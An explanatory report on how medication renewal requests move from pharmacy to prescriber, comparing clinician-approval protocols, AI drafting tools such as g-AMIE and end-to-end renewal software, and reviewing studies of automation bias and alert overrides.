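# Human review and end-to-end automation in clinical medication workflows

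## What are the steps from a medication request to a dose, and where can software decide?

A medication workflow is the series of steps from a request for a medicine to the dose a patient takes. Software has a part in most of these steps, and developers build it in two broad ways. A clinician-decides system gathers, checks and presents information, or prepares a draft, and a clinician approves each action before it takes effect. An end-to-end system decides on a request and carries out the decision without a person approving that case. US hospitals have added clinician-decides tools for electronic ordering, checking and dispensing piece by piece over nearly 50 years (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, 2023). End-to-end prescribing is new, and the main example in use is Utah's 2026 programme, in which software renews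 prescriptions for chronic conditions.

### From request to dose

For a long-term medicine, the chain starts with a request for more. The patient contacts the clinic, or the pharmacy does so by phone, fax or electronic message. Some pharmacy requests are automatic. Kareo's *Respond to Received Rx Renewal Messages*, a help page for users of its medical-practice software, says a pharmacy may send a message because the patient wanted more, or because it runs an automatic programme that sends a request when a prescription is about to expire or the last supply has gone out. In the second case, the software sends the request on the assumption that the patient still needs the drug.

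The next step is the decision to prescribe. For a new medicine, a physician or nurse practitioner decides after taking a history and making a diagnosis. For a medicine the patient already takes, the decision is usually made without the patient in the room. *Scenario*, a step-by-step table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes how a clinic handles these renewal requests. The e-prescribing software receives the pharmacy's message and tries to match it to a patient. An authorised member of the office staff then compares the request with a written protocol. If the request fits the protocol, that person approves it and the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a physician's review. Otherwise, the request goes to the prescriber, who can consult the last visit, laboratory results, the current medication list and insurance coverage. Clinics were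 therefore renewing medicines without a physician deciding each case before AI, though in the AHRQ process a person still reads the request and applies the protocol.

The checks that a careful reviewer makes on such a request are fairly well described. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) covers almost two years at a clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, where pharmacy students screened faxed requests before passing them to the patient's own clinician. The students looked for drug interactions and checked whether the patient had a follow-up appointment. If the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, they also looked for a recent kidney test, and for a blood pressure drug, they looked for a recent blood pressure and heart rate. Of their 184 recommendations, 43 were for laboratory tests and 23 for appointments, so more than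 a third concerned monitoring the patient rather than the prescription itself.

That reminder often reaches someone with little time. In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Finnish physicians said they received many requests, had no adequate time set aside for them, and had particular trouble with patients they had never met. They declined some requests because they did not know how to monitor the drug and found no treatment plan. For others, they had to weigh the risk of continuing the drug unmonitored against the risk of leaving the patient without it.

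The pharmacist checks the prescription next, usually knowing less about the patient than the prescriber. A community pharmacist may have only a dispensing record, which lists the medicines that pharmacies supplied and when, without laboratory results or clinical notes. Hospital pharmacists can see more, but when they check an order varies. Shermock and colleagues write that in US hospitals a pharmacist verifies nearly every order before the drug leaves storage, with exceptions for emergencies. In most of Finland, pharmacists check only some orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, and only on weekdays, and nurses can give the drug before the check.

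Dispensing and administration involve less judgement about whether the drug is right. The pharmacy supplies what the prescription specifies. In a US hospital, an automated cabinet keeps routine medicines locked until a pharmacist has verified the order, and a nurse then scans a barcode at the bedside to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. At home, administration is up to the patient, who decides each day whether to take the tablet. The last step is monitoring. Hospital software can collect measurements continuously and flag early signs of problems such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside hospital, someone has to order the blood test or take the blood pressure, and the patient's next request for tablets may prompt them to do so.

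### Refill and renewal

A refill is a further supply under a prescription that is still valid, while a renewal is a new authorisation to continue a medicine whose prescription has run out. The prescriber sets the number of refills at the outset, and the pharmacy does not need to ask again while any remain. Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, the technical rules of a large US e-prescribing network, requires no electronic message for these refills. Once they run out, the pharmacy sends a renewal request, and the prescriber can approve it, approve it with changes, deny it, replace it or mark it as pending, ideally within 48 hours. An approval is itself a prescription that the pharmacy can fill, and it can cover several future supplies. In one of the network's examples, a pharmacy asks for two refills of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the prescriber grants six.

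People often confuse "refill" and "renewal", even when they know the difference. The AHRQ table is headed "refill request" although its steps describe renewals, and Surescripts defines a renewal request as one for "additional refills". *Refills vs. renewals*, a local news item from Wisconsin, calls the distinction one of the most common sources of confusion on a prescription label. A service in Portugal falls between the two. Doctors there can prescribe certain medicines for 12 months, but pharmacists supply at most two months at a time and should first assess whether the patient still needs the drug, according to *Exploring the Evolving Role of Pharmaceutical Services in Community Pharmacies*.

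Confusing refills with renewals obscures what an AI system is deciding. "AI refills prescriptions" suggests that software has taken over a clerical step that a prescriber has already authorized, whereas "AI renews prescriptions" means that software now makes the prescriber's decision. The ambiguity also affects research. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians whether they would support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 23.5% for "refills" of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions, compared with 5% or less for new prescriptions. Any respondents who took "refill" strictly were judging a step that needs no sign-off today, so the 23.5% may overstate support for automated renewal.

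### Three meanings of "closed loop"

The term "closed loop" can also cause confusion. Writers on AI agents (software that plans and carries out tasks) use it for handling a job from start to finish. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a survey of the language models behind chatbots, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) foresee closed-loop systems that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without asking a clinician about each one. A system can be closed-loop in this sense without measuring the drug's effect on the patient.

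An engineer's controller reads a signal from the body, adjusts the treatment and reads the signal again. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 8,532 registered trials and found 184 in which software directly changed something like an infusion rate or a ventilator setting, without a person having to authorise each adjustment. About 130 of these trials concerned insulin, and far fewer concerned anaesthesia, oxygen or blood pressure support.

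Hospital pharmacists use "closed loop" in a third sense, for a system that tracks medication. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes one connected computer system that covers prescribing, transcribing, dispensing and administration, with a barcode or radio tag linking the drug to the patient and the prescription at the bedside. People still make the main decisions. At the university hospital in Hamburg, for example, a physician prescribes, a pharmacist checks the order and releases it for production, and a nurse gives the dose and records it, according to *The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process*. Shermock and colleagues call the pharmacist's earlier verification crucial because the bedside scan can confirm that the dose matches the order but cannot detect an error in the order itself.

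From here on, this report uses "end-to-end system" as people who write about AI agents use it, which includes Utah's service. It uses "feedback-controlled system" as engineers do, for systems such as automated insulin delivery, and "barcode tracking" for the hospital practice. The terms are kept separate because good results with one kind of system do not show that another works. An insulin system receives new glucose readings and can correct a poor dose, but software that wrongly renews a blood pressure drug gets no such feedback unless someone measures the patient's blood pressure and reports it.

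### Five designs for one prescription

Software can gather information only, draft an answer for a clinician to approve, act unless a clinician vetoes the action, act and leave a sample of cases for later checking, or act alone. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a scale that covers most of these designs. The scale, *CPT Appendix S*, is part of the code set that US clinicians use to report their services. The CPT Editorial Panel revised it in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer borders between its categories, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified on this scale, including insulin dosing.

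On this scale, "assistive" software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion. "Augmentative" software derives something new, such as a risk score, but does not interpret it. "Autonomous" software reaches its own conclusion, at one of three levels. At Level I, a clinician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action. Clinicians can step in, and they review the software's performance, typically over several interventions.

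Suppose a patient on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, has no refills left and asks for another 90-day supply. The patient has collected every supply on time, but the last blood pressure reading was high and the last kidney test is 14 months old. Lisinopril leaves the body through the kidneys and can raise potassium, so a prescriber would want a newer test.

| Design | Place on the AMA scale | When a clinician sees the request | What can still be stopped |
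|---|---|---|---|
| Software gathers | Assistive; augmentative if it adds a score | Before anyone has proposed an answer | Everything, since no prescription exists |
| Software drafts, clinician approves | Autonomous, Level I | Before issue, with a proposed answer attached | Everything, since the draft waits for approval |
| Software acts, clinician can veto | Autonomous, Level II | Before issue, if the clinician looks in time | The prescription, until the veto period ends |
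| Software acts, sample checked later | Autonomous, Level III | After issue, if the case falls in the sample | Tablets that the patient has not yet collected |
| Software acts alone | None | Only if someone raises a problem | Supply, if the pharmacist or the patient objects |

When software only gathers information, the clinician sees the blood pressure reading and the date of the kidney test on one screen and has to decide what to do. The decision may not be a simple yes or no. In Hilo, clinicians accepted only three of seven recommendations to change a dose, and Prudencio and Kim suggest that many are reluctant to raise lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg without seeing the patient. Here, the clinician is likely to prescribe a short supply at the old dose, order a blood test and schedule an appointment.

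A clinician who is given a draft judges an answer instead of writing one. If the draft reads "90 tablets, same dose", the clinician has to notice what is missing. This check, made before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, is called pre-issue review, and how thorough it is depends partly on the software's design. According to NextGen's *Renew Electronic Prescriptions*, the instructions for its clinic software, users can approve renewal requests in bulk but must deny them one at a time, with a reason for each. A clinician clearing a long queue could renew the lisinopril without opening the chart.

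Under the veto design, an unread alert lets the prescription go out, whereas an unread draft leaves the patient waiting. A similar design was tested in daGOAT, which LaRocco and colleagues describe as the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing they know of. An algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug to transplant patients, subject to a physician's veto. Some of the researchers behind the trial later surveyed 2,708 physicians in China. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that 55% saw the decision whether to extend a current therapy, which is the lisinopril case, as a suitable place to start. They also report that 66% preferred AI that leaves the physician the last word, but this is inferred from a question about whether physicians valued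 their own autonomy above a model's clinical efficacy.

When reviewers check only a sample of cases, the prescription may reach the pharmacy within minutes. If they read one case in twenty, there is a 95% chance that no reviewer will see this one. This is retrospective review, a check after the decision has taken effect, and it is better suited to finding faults that recur across many patients than to protecting an individual patient. A reviewer who does notice the old kidney test can send the pharmacy an electronic cancellation. These messages are routine, and the Surescripts network carried 277.8 million of them in 2025. If the patient already has the tablets at home, someone has to contact the patient.

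The AMA scale has no level for software acting alone, since even Level III requires clinicians to oversee performance. The pharmacist still checks the prescription, because an end-to-end renewal system ends at the pharmacy. But a pharmacist with only a dispensing record would see that a patient collects lisinopril on time, without seeing the patient's kidney function or blood pressure.

Other scales number these designs differently, so "level 3" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. Ye and colleagues' top level, L3, is software that drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, which the AMA puts at Level I. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), Level 3 is software that runs whole clinical workflows and passes exceptions to people. "Human in the loop" is also imprecise. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng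 (2026) reserve the term for systems in which AI drives the decision and calls on people selectively, and they note that many products with that label leave the decision to a person.

One product can also combine designs. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that acts alone on some patients and only supports the clinician on others, according to set criteria. Passing a case to a clinician is called escalation. The lisinopril patient would need only one rule, which is to escalate if the last kidney test is more than 12 months old. The software can apply that rule only if it has access to laboratory results.

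## How do systems that leave the decision to a clinician work?

Several US health systems already apply rules like the kidney-test check to renewal requests but leave the decision to a person. The software finds the relevant parts of the patient's record, compares them with a protocol and shows the result beside the request. Researchers have measured how fast requests move through such systems and how often clinicians approve them, but have rarely counted the mistakes.

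### From the pharmacy's message to the clinician's queue

Penn Medicine, an academic health system based in Philadelphia, processes about 11 million refills a year. Until 2018, its prescribers had to search each chart themselves to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* (Tokazewski, Peifer and Howell, 2022) describes the protocols that now do much of that searching.

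The software first matches the request to a patient and to a drug on the medication list, since each drug or drug class has its own protocol. It then fetches the dates of the last and next visits, the latest vital signs and the laboratory results. The protocol is a list of yes-or-no rules about these data. Time rules require a recent enough visit or test, and measurement rules require an acceptable result. Every rule must hold for the request to pass. The clinician sees the rules that hold in green and those that fail in red.

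For the lisinopril patient, a 12-month limit on kidney tests and a limit on blood pressure would each produce a red line. If only a test or visit is overdue, a nurse or medical assistant at Penn can prepare the laboratory order or book the appointment before passing the request on. If a result is abnormal, as this patient's blood pressure is, the request goes straight to the prescriber. If the request meets every rule, a nurse can approve the renewal and a prescriber cosigns it.

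Writing the rules takes time. Penn's software vendor estimates that one protocol takes 10 hours to build and test, and a committee of clinicians has to agree on every line. Two common blood pressure treatments need different checks because beta-blockers can slow the heart, while drugs like lisinopril can raise potassium. Penn also made its rule for measuring carbamazepine levels in the blood depend on the department, because psychiatrists who prescribe the drug for bipolar disorder measure them, but neurologists who prescribe it for seizures usually do not. The health system went from 6 protocols to 83 in five years. Of all its requests, 58% now pass a protocol, 24% fail one and 18% concern drugs without a protocol.

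A pass means only that the recorded data satisfy the rules. Penn's protocols do not check for drug interactions, which separate alerts cover. A patient can also have a recent visit and a normal blood test on record without taking the tablets.

### The Mayo Clinic's chart check

*Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of such a display on renewals. It compared two Mayo Clinic primary care practices that received a chart check for blood pressure drugs with two that did not.

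Before the project, pharmacy requests reached the prescriber's inbox without the patient's latest blood pressure, last visit or laboratory results. The chart check put those data under the request. A green tick meant the data were current, and a red cross meant something was missing or out of date. Blood pressure readings counted as current for 24 months and laboratory results for 12 months. A link showed up to three recent values and any tests already on order. For patients of childbearing age, the software also checked for a positive pregnancy test in the past year.

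Mayo introduced the display in July and August 2022. For each pair of practices, Matulis and colleagues compared the change in the share of patients with hypertension whose recorded blood pressure was below 140/90, from the first half of the year to the last five months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all the practices equally. There were about 27,000 patients with hypertension in the practices with the chart check and about 28,000 in the comparison practices.

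The chart check had no detectable effect on blood pressure. The two groups' changes differed by 0.07 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 4.1), so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The approval figures also don't suggest that clinicians became much more selective. Clinicians approved 90% of the 19,968 requests, although only 46% had all their monitoring up to date. Even if they approved all of those, they must also have approved at least 8,717 (81%) of the other 10,712.

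Those approvals were not necessarily mistakes. A clinician can renew the drug and order the missing test at the same time, and stopping a blood pressure drug over an old blood test may do more harm than continuing it. Matulis and colleagues leave it to later work to study prescribing safety and whether clinicians ordered more tests. This last omission is a serious gap, because the most direct benefit to expect from a display of overdue tests is more testing.

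Several features of the project made an effect on blood pressure hard to detect. All four practices were already running other campaigns to control hypertension. The display appeared only on requests from pharmacies, while the outcome covered every patient with hypertension, including those who made no request in those months. Physicians' inboxes had also grown since the pandemic, which may have left less attention for each renewal. Some physicians asked whether a red cross made them responsible for the overdue item. The project team told them that it did not and that the information was only for their awareness, so it is not very surprising that they kept approving requests.

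Matulis and colleagues had the impression that most clinicians found the display helpful for getting through requests, but they did not measure time or satisfaction, so the effect on workload is unknown. They also did not assign practices at random. Most of the patients were white and spoke English, so results might differ in clinics that serve other populations.

### Protocols that let nurses and pharmacists approve

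At Mayo, the extra information went to the same busy prescribers, but other health systems give routine approvals to staff with more time for them. Tokazewski and colleagues estimate that nurse approval could save a full-time primary care clinician 15 to 30 minutes a day, based on 10 to 25 requests a day. They call for further study of whether requests are handled faster.

*Implementation of a Multidisciplinary Medication Refill Protocol* (Khan, Kram and colleagues, 2023) describes how two family medicine clinics in Milwaukee sent all refill requests to a dedicated nurse, who handled them by protocol and passed on only those that needed a physician. At the first clinic, the median time to complete a request fell from 383 to 79 minutes for residents, who are physicians in training. Completion times also varied much less, with their average standard deviation falling from 14.5 days to 6.

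The early gain may not have lasted. Across both clinics from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, the median was 694 minutes for residents, 559 for senior physicians and 426 for nurses. The protocol left physicians with the harder requests, which probably explains part of the gap between groups. All these times run from when a request was opened to when it was closed, so they measure how long patients waited rather than how long anyone worked. Khan and colleagues do not report how often the nurse approved a request that a physician would have refused.

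University Hospitals in Cleveland assigned two pharmacists to review prescription requests. According to Pharmacy Times' *Case Study*, they first check that the dose and instructions match the prescriber's most recent note, then review laboratory results, kidney or liver function and drug interactions. If the treatment isn't working, they refer the patient for an adjustment. Between June 2024 and June 2025 they approved 4,464 requests in primary care and 9,647 in endocrinology. According to Pharmacy Times' *ADA 2026* (2026), the programme covers only adults with active long-term prescriptions, and prescribers still handle new treatments. A nurse practitioner there told Pharmacy Times that the pharmacists have caught overdue tests, interactions and unsuitable doses, including cases involving metformin, a diabetes drug that requires kidney monitoring. This suggests that the pharmacists review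 requests carefully, but their error rate can't be calculated without a count of the problems they missed.

Claims about time saved need some care. At one large health system, a central team of 19 pharmacy technicians, 10 nurses and 5 pharmacists handles over 50,000 renewal requests a month at an average of 2.8 minutes each, according to a description in the library of the American Academy of Ambulatory Care Nursing. A companion description puts the saving for clinics at 25,000 hours a month, or about half an hour per request. *Time optimization in primary care* (Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured average of just under two minutes across 100 renewal appointments with eight Portuguese general practitioners. At that pace, 50,000 renewals would take physicians about 1,600 hours. American clinics may also spend time on phone calls and messages, but hardly enough to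 explain such a large difference.

Quick approvals may also leave out the checks that make a review worthwhile. In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, a physician at MedStar Health, a US health system, praised the remote nurse practitioners who had taken over renewals for doing more than signing. They looked back through the chart and noticed patients who had not had a visit in a year and a half or whose last blood pressure was too high.

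### AI that takes a history but may not give advice

Unlike a protocol, which can use only what is already in the record, conversational AI can ask the patient for more information. But a patient who is describing symptoms will often ask what is wrong and what to take. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer that must leave those answers to a physician.

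One part of g-AMIE interviews the patient by text. Another checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation specific to that patient, including one about medication. When the interview ends, a separate program writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician then reviews the note beside the full transcript, can edit the note or the message, and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours later because nobody has to supervise the conversation live.

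Actors performed each of 60 scripted cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and another group of physicians rated the outcome.

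| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

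Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. Physicians normally test possible diagnoses aloud as they go, and these physicians had no training in withholding them or in interviewing by text. The results therefore do not show that g-AMIE takes a better history than clinicians do in their own clinics, but they do show that software can mostly keep to the ban while gathering enough for a physician to work with. g-AMIE was weaker on treatment than on diagnosis. By an automated count, its plans contained only 38.5% of the next steps the case writers had specified, though the human groups' plans contained even fewer.

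Review took about 40% less physician time than text consultations had taken in an earlier study of AMIE, but the reviewing physicians found the editing demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than people did. They thought that about 40% of note sections, across all three groups, needed a clinically significant change. Yet their edits to g-AMIE's notes did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases, including the 21.7% of cases in which they made it worse. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the independent raters had a different idea of a good note than the reviewing physicians did.

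A related system has since been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults talked to AMIE before an urgent care visit at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and a physician watched every conversation live. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but in three cases they stepped in to clarify or correct something. In one of these, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The study had no comparison group, and its patients were younger than the clinic's usual patients.

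The clinician seeing the patient was supposed to read the transcript and summary before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned (27%), clinicians said they had not had a chance to read them. AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the documents. Better integration should help. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the summary before their usual preparation time, because it made them review the same patient twice.

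### Language models in the renewal queue

Companies now sell language models specifically for renewal requests. *How an AI agent handles prescription refill requests, and where it stops* (Demirsar, 2026) describes a telephone agent from Hello Patient that confirms who is calling, records the medicine and the pharmacy, and passes a complete request to the person who approves it. Foundation Health offers software that works inside the health record, where it compares the chart with the pharmacist's protocol, looks for duplicate requests and calculates the patient's remaining supply. In its marketing, the company claims twice as many authorisations per full-time employee.

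Keeping a person in charge of approval is consistent with the findings of Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. They heard from 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025 and found that products sold as autonomous agents were working under near-total human oversight.

There is little public evidence on how well language models prepare renewals. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing health assistants, includes refill tasks. Its scoring guide covers whether the assistant chose the correct medication and a suitable pharmacy, and whether the refill was valid. An assistant earns the top score by planning ahead, for instance by setting up a pharmacy before attempting the refill. A model could have all of these useful skills and still let a dangerous dose through.

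*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing failures of clinical AI, contains an example of this. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis, new to the practice, asked for more methotrexate. Her outside records listed 10 mg without saying how often, and her pill bottle said daily. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and daily use can be fatal. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended the daily dose with folic acid and routine monitoring. One example can't show how often such errors happen, but it shows a weakness of checking only visits and test results. Her blood counts and liver tests were normal, so a protocol limited to those would have passed the request. Comparing the instructions with the last clinical note, as the Cleveland pharmacists did, would have exposed the missing schedule.

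### Wrong facts, missing facts and framing

A clinician who works from a summary depends on what it contains. Research on other clinical documents gives some idea of the usual faults. Eleven AI tools that write notes from recorded consultations scored up to 23 points below clinicians on a 50-point quality scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), a digest of a study of five standardised visits. HMP Global Learning Network reports that ChatGPT-5 used correct diagnosis codes 79.3% of the time in letters asking insurers to approve kidney treatments, and that most errors involved the stage of kidney disease or inconsistent diagnoses within a letter. A wrong stage would also matter in a renewal, because many drugs need a lower dose when the kidneys fail.

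Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models write letters to insurers about 45 invented patients. The clinical arguments were strong, but the letters often lacked billing codes, the length of treatment requested or an adequate follow-up plan. Ye and colleagues point out that software for extracting facts from notes often misses negations and misreads abbreviations, so it could record "no longer takes warfarin" as a current prescription. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when working in sequence, because later agents built on earlier errors.

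A summary can also be accurate and still steer the decision. In one of g-AMIE's notes, the software missed pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that gallbladder inflammation was less likely. That argument is more persuasive to a physician than an omission alone would be. The methotrexate draft has a similar effect because the folic acid and planned blood tests make it look carefully prepared. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes clinicians more likely to accept such a draft. Showing the source data next to the proposal, as g-AMIE's transcript view does, at least lets the clinician check one against the other.

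Checking a draft can use up the time it saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports this for AI-drafted replies to patients, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations from a rural health system. The researchers have not yet timed clinicians at work, but according to Patient Care Online (2026), they plan to measure actual editing time.

### Delay and queues

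The patient waits until someone reads the summary, however good it is. Northwestern University, in an account of its own nurse protocol, notes that clinics where physicians train are especially prone to delay because residents spend much of their time elsewhere. In Milwaukee, Khan and colleagues attributed the longest waits to causes including missing information, required visits, holidays and busy hospital rotations. The central renewal team in the AAACN description promises an answer within two business days, or one if the request is urgent. Even one day can be too long for some drugs. A physician writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) recalled a patient who was in the emergency room by the time an inhaler request went through.

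Closer supervision makes it harder for physicians to keep up with reviews. Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, requires a physician to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the number of conversations it can hold depends on how many physicians are on duty. g-AMIE avoids that limit by letting the physician review later, but the patient gets no advice until then.

Some requests in the queue need no clinical judgement. The coordinator of the Cleveland programme estimated that pharmacists deny about a third of requests, usually because the request names the wrong prescriber, duplicates another or is for a drug that has already been stopped. Software could set most of these aside for quick confirmation, provided the medication list is up to date.

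## How many errors does a clinician's review catch?

A clinician's approval protects the patient only if the clinician notices when a request is wrong. Data on how many wrong renewals clinicians catch in daily practice are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors.

### Therapeutic decision or technical task?

The Finnish study mentioned earlier, *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, examined whether physicians treat renewal as a therapeutic decision or a technical task. In 2019, a researcher sat with five physicians at a health centre near Helsinki for 31 to 73 minutes each while they worked through requests and thought aloud. Seven other physicians then discussed the subject in groups. They said renewal was both, since they wanted to consider the treatment but time pressure made renewal a technical task.

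Poor records were part of the problem. The clinic's medication list was rarely up to date because drugs prescribed elsewhere did not appear on it automatically. The national prescription database was slow and full of duplicates, and the physicians estimated it gave them only "an educated guess" of what a patient was taking. They therefore felt a full medication review should wait for an appointment. That is reasonable given those records, but it means the person approving a renewal may not see the approval as the time for a thorough check.

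The physicians also put more effort into some renewals than others. They considered melatonin, antihistamines and paracetamol "harmless" or "kind" drugs that needed little monitoring. If a patient had regular follow-up, they would renew even warfarin, a blood thinner that requires frequent tests, without asking for a separate check-up. These shortcuts save time and are probably safe for most patients, but they fail when the follow-up has stopped without the physician noticing.

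The study covered only 12 physicians at one health centre and did not count errors. Review there may be better than average because each resident has a personal physician and the physicians knew someone was watching.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both effects in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree.

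Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a mock prescribing system. Every patient's list contained one drug dangerous to that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients and flagged the dangerous drug for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and could check them against a drug reference in the system.

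Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. They missed it in 8.3% when the software flagged it and in 77.8% when the software flagged the wrong drug. They withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of cases when given a false warning, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Longer cases and interruptions had no clear effect on automation bias.

Faulty alerts were therefore worse than none, but on these figures, people would miss fewer errors with software than without it if it flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous drugs. This assumes that people trust the alerts equally however often they fail, which is unlikely.

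Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a similar comparison with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists checked a photograph of a filled bottle against a reference picture of the right tablets. Half had an AI that marked whether features such as colour and imprint matched. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

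| Share of dangerous or wrong drugs caught | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students checking prescriptions (Lyell and colleagues) | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% |
| Pharmacists checking bottles, AI without certainty chart (Lester and colleagues) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 76.7% |
| Pharmacists checking bottles, AI with certainty chart (Lester and colleagues) | 81.2% | 96.1% | 83.3% |

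Wrong advice harmed the pharmacists' performance much less than the students', probably in part because the pharmacists had both pictures on the screen and could check the AI at a glance, whereas the students had to look something up. Renewal is closer to the students' task, because the deciding fact may be in an old laboratory result or a specialist's letter. The pharmacists' figures for wrong advice are also imprecise, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong bottles that the AI approved. The gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30.

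Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

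Training in AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the ordinary recommendations, while the other received ones with deliberate errors in three cases.

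The first group scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning and the second group scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the faulty cases was probably closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

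The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those with the usual resources. Physicians may therefore benefit from a model that is sometimes wrong, though the two trials are not directly comparable.

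Citing sources can make software's advice easier to check, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer exam-style questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Physicians did so in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 23 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it.

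Explanations also give clinicians only limited help in catching an AI's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct warnings. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction alerts, ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems.

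Clinicians tend to override more specific alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The override rate was 52% in family and internal medicine, where many renewals take place, and 14% in inpatient care.

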